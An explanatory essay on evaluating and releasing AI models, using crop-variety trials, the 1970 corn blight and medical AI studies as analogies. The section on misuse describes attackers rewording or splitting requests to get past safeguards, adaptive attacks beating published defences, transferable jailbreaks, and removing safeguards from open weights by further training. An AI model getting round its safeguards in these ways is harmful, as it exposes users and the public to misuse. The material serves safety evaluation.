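In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, sets out a voluntary procedure. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, which the developers and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of government access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

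The order rules out mandatory licensing. But the recall of Fable 5, ten days after the president signed the order, showed that the government can use export controls to take a model off the market, which gives companies a strong reason to volunteer.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by August but did not plan to publish it. Nolan's sources say that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but that it does not clearly define either condition. They also say that it appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, points out that a developer can hardly challenge a decision based on classified evidence and an undefined standard.

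One reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers could otherwise train their models to pass. This reason does not apply to the timetable, the standard of proof or the right to appeal, all of which seed authorities make public.

Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so that the government tests nearly the same version that users will receive. This follows good trial practice, but 30 days may cover only a single season of use.

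The European Union relies on inspection powers. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to hold a developer accountable for a model, but they do not in themselves require a staged release.

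Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter American rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

That wait would apply to a company's own use of a model, which a staged public release does not restrict. Seed law has no such rule, and a breeder may cross a promising line with others years before officials approve it. The breeder can take this risk because a bad cross stays in the trial plots until someone notices. An AI model that helps to write its successor's training data and tests could pass on a fault and make it harder to find.

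## What is learned only after release

After a wheat variety passes its official trials, farmers grow it on land where it was never tested, often with less fertiliser than the trials used, and for years in which its diseases keep evolving. An AI system is likewise exposed to new users, new software and new methods of attack after release. Even good trials leave some questions about both that can be answered only by observing them after release.

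### From trial plots to farms

*Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2014) compared yields in Germany's official trials from 1983 to 2012 with average yields on German farms. The table shows how far farm yields were below trial yields, and how fast each rose in decitonnes per hectare per year.

| Crop | Gap in 1983 | Gap in 2012 | Yearly gain in trials | Yearly gain on farms |
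|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter wheat | 24% | 23% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Spring barley | 30% | 28% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Winter rye | 39% | 43% | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Grain maize | 30% | 24% | 1.56 | 1.33 |

In 2012, winter wheat yielded 24 decitonnes more in trials than on farms. Trial plots receive the best local treatment, whereas farmers stop adding fertiliser or fungicide when the extra grain would no longer pay for it. Laidig and colleagues also point to rising costs, policies that discourage fertiliser and pesticides, and changes in which crops farmers plant. Trials also contain newer varieties. New varieties raised yields by about 0.53 decitonnes a year, so if farmers' varieties were on average five years older than those in the trials, age would account for about 2.7 decitonnes of the gap.

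Farm yields have lagged behind trial results elsewhere too. In the US Central Plains, Rife and Poland estimated that wheat breeding raised yields by 1.1% a year, while farm yields in Kansas rose by 0.13%, which was not statistically significant. The Dutch university WUR reports that wheat yields on farms in north-west Europe levelled off after the mid-1990s, although official trials showed that new varieties kept improving.

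These gaps would hardly affect the choice of variety if every variety lost the same share of its yield on farms. In *Data-driven decentralized breeding increases prediction accuracy in a challenging crop production environment*, de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues (2021) tested whether varieties rank the same on farms as at research stations. They grew 400 types of durum wheat at Ethiopian research stations, then sent 41 of them to 1,165 farms in the same agroecological zone. Each farmer grew three of the 41 beside a commercial variety.

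Predictions based on station yields and genetic data had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.046 with yields on the farms, so they put about 52% of pairs of wheats in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Predictions based on results from farms did better, but only reached 0.109, or about 55% of pairs. For farmers' overall opinion of each wheat, the shares were 57% and 63%.

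Yields from single small plots vary a lot by chance, so even a perfect method would misplace many pairs. But station yields predicted the next season's station yields, with a correlation of up to 0.248, better than they predicted yields on nearby farms. One reason may be that some farms were colder than any of the stations.

### The tricot method

Farm trials have their own difficulties. In older participatory trials, farmers often judged varieties at a single field day and discovered how they really performed only after planting them at home. *Tricot*, short for "triadic comparison of technology options", makes each farm a small trial. De Sousa, van Etten and colleagues (2024), in *The tricot approach*, describe how it works:

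1. Organisers choose perhaps a dozen varieties and divide them into sets of three, so that every variety meets the others on many farms.
2. Each farmer receives one set without the varieties' names and grows all three.
3. For yield, taste and other traits, the farmer reports which variety was best and which was worst.
4. A statistical model combines the rankings from all the farms, and the farmers learn the names.

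Each farm is an incomplete block of three plots. Testing 12 varieties typically takes about 150 farms, which gives each variety about 37 plots. Over 12 years, the method has covered about 150,000 farmer-managed plots.

Small blocks provide less information per plot, because they compare fewer varieties directly. With *t* varieties in blocks of *k*, the efficiency relative to complete blocks is

*t*/(*t* − 1) × (*k* − 1)/*k*.

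In a Rwandan comparison of 11 varieties, the relative efficiency of tricot plots was 11/10 × 2/3 = 0.73, so 465 of them gave about as much information as 341 plots in complete blocks. Even after this adjustment, a tricot plot cost $4.45, 27% less than the $6.10 for a conventional plot. Part of the saving came from smaller plots, which need less seed.

Farmers' rankings are also accurate enough for breeding. *Estimating on-farm genotypic performance and variability using ranking data* (Dorado-Betancourt, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings with measured yields in four sets of trials of groundnut, maize and sweet potato, and found a genetic correlation of at least 0.96 between the two. But rankings don't record the size of each difference, so breeders need about 30% more plots for the same precision. Rankings also can't show whether all three varieties were poor.

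Farmers may not use better information even when they have it. In Central America, 146 of 739 tricot farmers (20%) were growing a variety from the trial three years later, compared with 74 of 394 (19%) in group trials. *Innovative approaches to integrating gender into conventional maize breeding* reports that farmers in Zimbabwe, especially women, often said they preferred certain varieties in trials but grew others at home.

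An AI developer could copy the design by giving volunteers three unnamed versions to use in their own work for a few weeks. It would be better to ask for a ranking at the end than after each answer, because people who have just received advice don't yet know whether it was any good, just as farmers can't rank yield until after the harvest.

### Medical AI in new hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the clearest evidence on how AI systems perform outside the places where developers tested them. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan evaluated a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, had supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model assigned the first a higher risk score 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76–83%. It raised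 alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same measure ranged from 55% to 73% across nine hospitals in one network, so a hospital considering the model would have learned little from the average.

In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found a likely reason for some of the variation. In Michigan data, the model scored 62% on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the team excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis, the score fell to 47%, no better than guessing. The model may therefore have been detecting doctors' suspicions, in which case its results would depend on how early each hospital's doctors order tests.

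Other systems have kept their accuracy. In 2025 Arthur Brant and colleagues checked Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease using about 4,500 patients from 45 sites in southern India. The system identified about 97% of severe cases and correctly cleared about 96% of the other patients. Photographs of the retina probably vary less between clinics than medical records do. Because a developer can't know in advance whether a system will stay accurate, each new kind of site needs specialists to check a random sample of cases, including some that the system cleared.

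### How varieties age

A variety can also decline at a site where it once did well. When many farmers grow a wheat that resists a fungus, most spores that land on it die. A mutant spore that can infect the wheat has little competition in those fields, so it multiplies quickly. Its advantage grows as more farmers plant the variety.

Long trial series can measure this *ageing effect*, because many official trials grow each variety both with and without fungicide. Suppose a new wheat yields 10 tonnes with fungicide and 9.2 without. Ten years later, in a worse season, it yields 9 with and 7.6 without. The season affects both plots, but the gap has grown from 0.8 to 1.4 tonnes, so disease now reduces the untreated yield by an extra 0.6 tonnes. If the fungicide no longer protects the wheat completely, the true loss is larger.

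*Long-term breeding progress of yield, yield-related, and disease resistance traits* (Laidig, Feike and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to German trials from 1988 to 2019. Over ten years, the gap grew by 0.28 tonnes per hectare in winter wheat and 0.57 in triticale, a cross between wheat and rye. Few diseases affected triticale at first, but mildew began adapting to it around 1995 and brown rust around 2000. Some resistance fails suddenly, as when Warrior, a new form of yellow rust, completely overcame the resistance of some varieties.

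*Continuing genetic improvement and biases in genetic gain estimates* (Raymond, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) reports that in UK trials, untreated yields fell over the first ten years by 0.9 tonnes per hectare for winter wheat, 0.6 for spring barley and 0.3 for winter barley. These figures measure the fall in untreated yield itself, so they are not directly comparable with the German ones.

Raymond and colleagues found that yields also dropped slightly after the first two years of trials even with fungicide, so disease does not explain every decline. Varieties that are promoted have often been lucky in their first trials. Breeders also supply small, carefully selected lots of seed for those trials, while later trials eventually use the seed that farmers buy. An AI developer would create a similar drop in performance by testing a model with more computing time per answer than customers receive.

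### How misuse adapts

People who want an AI model to break its rules also adapt. When a safeguard blocks one kind of request, they may reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts, or switch to a model with weaker protection. Tests against last year's attacks therefore overstate how well a safeguard works now.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues designed attacks against each of 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but more than 90% of the new attacks succeeded against most of the 12.

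Attackers can adapt faster than a fungus because they choose their next attempt deliberately and share what works. Developers can also respond faster than wheat breeders. They can retrain a classifier in days, while breeding a new source of resistance into wheat takes years.

A developer could adapt the breeders' method to measure how a safeguard ages, by testing the same model with and without it. Suppose current attacks succeed 80% of the time without the safeguard and 5% with it. If the figures a year later are 80% and 20%, the safeguard has weakened. A fall in misuse would be harder to interpret, because the people responsible may have moved to another company's model.

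### The American corn blight of 1970

Ageing usually affects one variety at a time, but in 1970 a disease attacked most of the US maize crop at once because nearly all the hybrids shared one trait.

A maize plant has male flowers in its tassel and female flowers on its ears. To produce hybrid seed, growers plant two lines side by side and have to keep the mother line from pollinating itself. For decades, workers did this by pulling off the tassels. In the 1940s breeders discovered Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stopped plants from producing working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and seeds inherit it from the mother, so companies could add the trait to many lines.

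The Texas trait saved so much labour that by 1970 it was in 85–90% of US maize. Farmers could still choose among many brands. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* recounts the argument of Pat Mooney, a critic of large seed companies, that the brand names disguised how alike the plants were.

The trait left corn susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, a disease that had seldom done serious damage in the United States. The new race produced a toxin that was especially harmful to plants with Texas cytoplasm. According to Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017), scientists discovered this race in the Philippines in 1961, and it appeared in the Corn Belt, the main US maize region, in 1969. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about this susceptibility.

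Warning of the epidemic came in 1969, when unusually severe blight appeared on maize with the trait in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes Art Hooker, a plant scientist at the University of Illinois, who wrote in spring 1970 that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". By then, companies had produced that year's seed.

The blight spread north from Florida during a warm, wet summer. According to the website Webgrower, the disease had already ruined millions of acres in the Southeast by 1 August, when the US Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record harvest of 4.7 billion bushels. Officials began to lower their forecasts a week later. Bruns reports a final loss of about 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024)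 puts the loss at 16%, or about $8 billion in today's money.

The epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies went back to using ordinary cytoplasm and hiring teenagers to pull tassels. Some maize planted in 1971 still carried the Texas trait, but the weather was less favourable to the fungus.

More trial sites in the 1960s would not have revealed the danger unless the new race was present at one of them. Even then, if every hybrid and control had Texas cytoplasm, the results would have looked like a bad year, with no difference between varieties. A useful trial needed at least one control with ordinary cytoplasm, and someone had to expose the plants to foreign races of the fungus under confinement.

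Uniformity leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes a disaster more likely. Suppose each of ten equally popular hybrids has a 10% chance of losing half its yield. The expected loss is 5% of the crop whether or not the hybrids share a weakness. But the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their risks are independent and one in ten if they share the weakness.

### Errors that AI models share

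AI models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models choosing wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

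This makes a second model less useful as a check on the first. Suppose three models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. A majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all fail on the same questions. A hospital that buys three products may also find that all three use the same underlying model, just as many seed brands shared one cytoplasm.

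Models that make similar mistakes on exam questions may not be vulnerable to the same attacks. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues tested for shared vulnerability more directly by developing attacks on models with public weights and trying them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded in most cases against GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time against Claude 2, so the weakness was partly shared. Those models are now old, and developers would need to repeat the test on current ones.

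Developers and large customers could reduce the risk by recording which products depend on the same model, safeguards or training data. When someone finds a serious fault in one model, others should test their own models for it. A developer should also include at least one control from a different model family in its trials, for the same reason that maize trials needed a plant with ordinary cytoplasm.

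### What observation cannot show

Some effects of AI emerge only after months of ordinary use. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, propose a six-stage procedure for studying them. In their example, a school worries that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators turn the worry into something they can observe, such as how often teachers still check the chatbot's material. They then run tests with people in realistic conditions and keep monitoring after adoption. Using the same definitions at many schools would make the results comparable.

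Monitoring alone cannot show that the chatbot caused a change, because users choose their systems. Suppose a new wheat is no better than the old one, and there are equal numbers of good and poor farms. Good farms get 9 tonnes from either wheat and poor farms get 7, but 60% of good farms adopt the new wheat and only 20% of poor farms do. The new wheat then averages 8.5 tonnes and the old one 7.7. The apparent gain of 0.8 tonnes comes entirely from the difference in which farms adopted the new wheat. Skilled programmers who adopt a new AI model early could make it look better in the same way.

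Reports of harm are also incomplete. If 1,000 users suffer a harm each month and 1% report it, the developer receives 10 reports. If news coverage raises the reporting rate to 3%, the developer receives 30, although the harm has not increased. People who do not realise that an AI's advice was wrong will not report it. A developer can therefore learn from reports that a problem exists, but needs a random sample of conversations to estimate how common it is.

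Once everyone has the new version, there is no concurrent control group using the old one. A rise in some misbehaviour may come from the new version or from changes in how people use it. Rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied from week to week even while the same model was deployed. Plant scientists could identify Texas cytoplasm as the problem partly because some farmers still grew maize without it.

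### Keeping the old version as a control

A developer can keep comparing the new version with the old one after general release by leaving a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version. With 500 million weekly users, a 0.1% group would be 500,000 people. If each had one conversation a week, it would take about five weeks to collect the 2.4 million conversations needed to detect a doubling of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

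The arrangement has several costs:

- The control group goes without any improvements, which is hard to justify if the new version fixes a serious danger.
- The developer has to keep computers and staff available for the old version.
- Attackers have had longer to study the old version, so the developer must either leave known weaknesses open or repair them and change the control.
- Users may resent the assignment, and those who switch to another account or product weaken the comparison.

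A cheaper option is a shadow run of the old version on a random sample of current requests. This avoids most of these problems but does not measure users' reactions.

One control may not be enough. Raymond and colleagues used old wheat varieties as controls to estimate how fast newer ones had improved between 2005 and 2015. The estimate was 0.050 tonnes per hectare a year with the variety Alchemy as the only control and 0.029 with Claire. They recommend at least two long-term controls. An AI developer could keep the last two major versions as controls for a fixed period, such as six months, and end the comparison early if either one proves dangerous.

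### Withdrawing a bad release

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it within about a day, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Farmers who discovered blight in August 1970 could not replace their crop until the next spring, and even then they depended on how much safe seed the seed companies had produced. *Recent advances in the population biology and management* reports that South Africa removed maize with Texas cytoplasm from its breeding programmes after an outbreak in 1974. This protected later varieties but not the crop already in the ground.

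Rolling back software does not undo the effects it has already had. Faulty code may already be running in other companies' products, and a patient may have acted on bad advice. Withdrawal also harms people who depend on the model, especially if it happens without notice. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the previous version ready and by recording which customers used the faulty one, so that they can warn them.

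Published model weights are more like seed, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and copying them, as farmers can save grain from a variety that has left the official list. Copying weights takes minutes instead of a growing season, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but cannot make anyone switch. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence before publishing weights than before releasing a hosted model, and should test how people could misuse the model after removing its safeguards.
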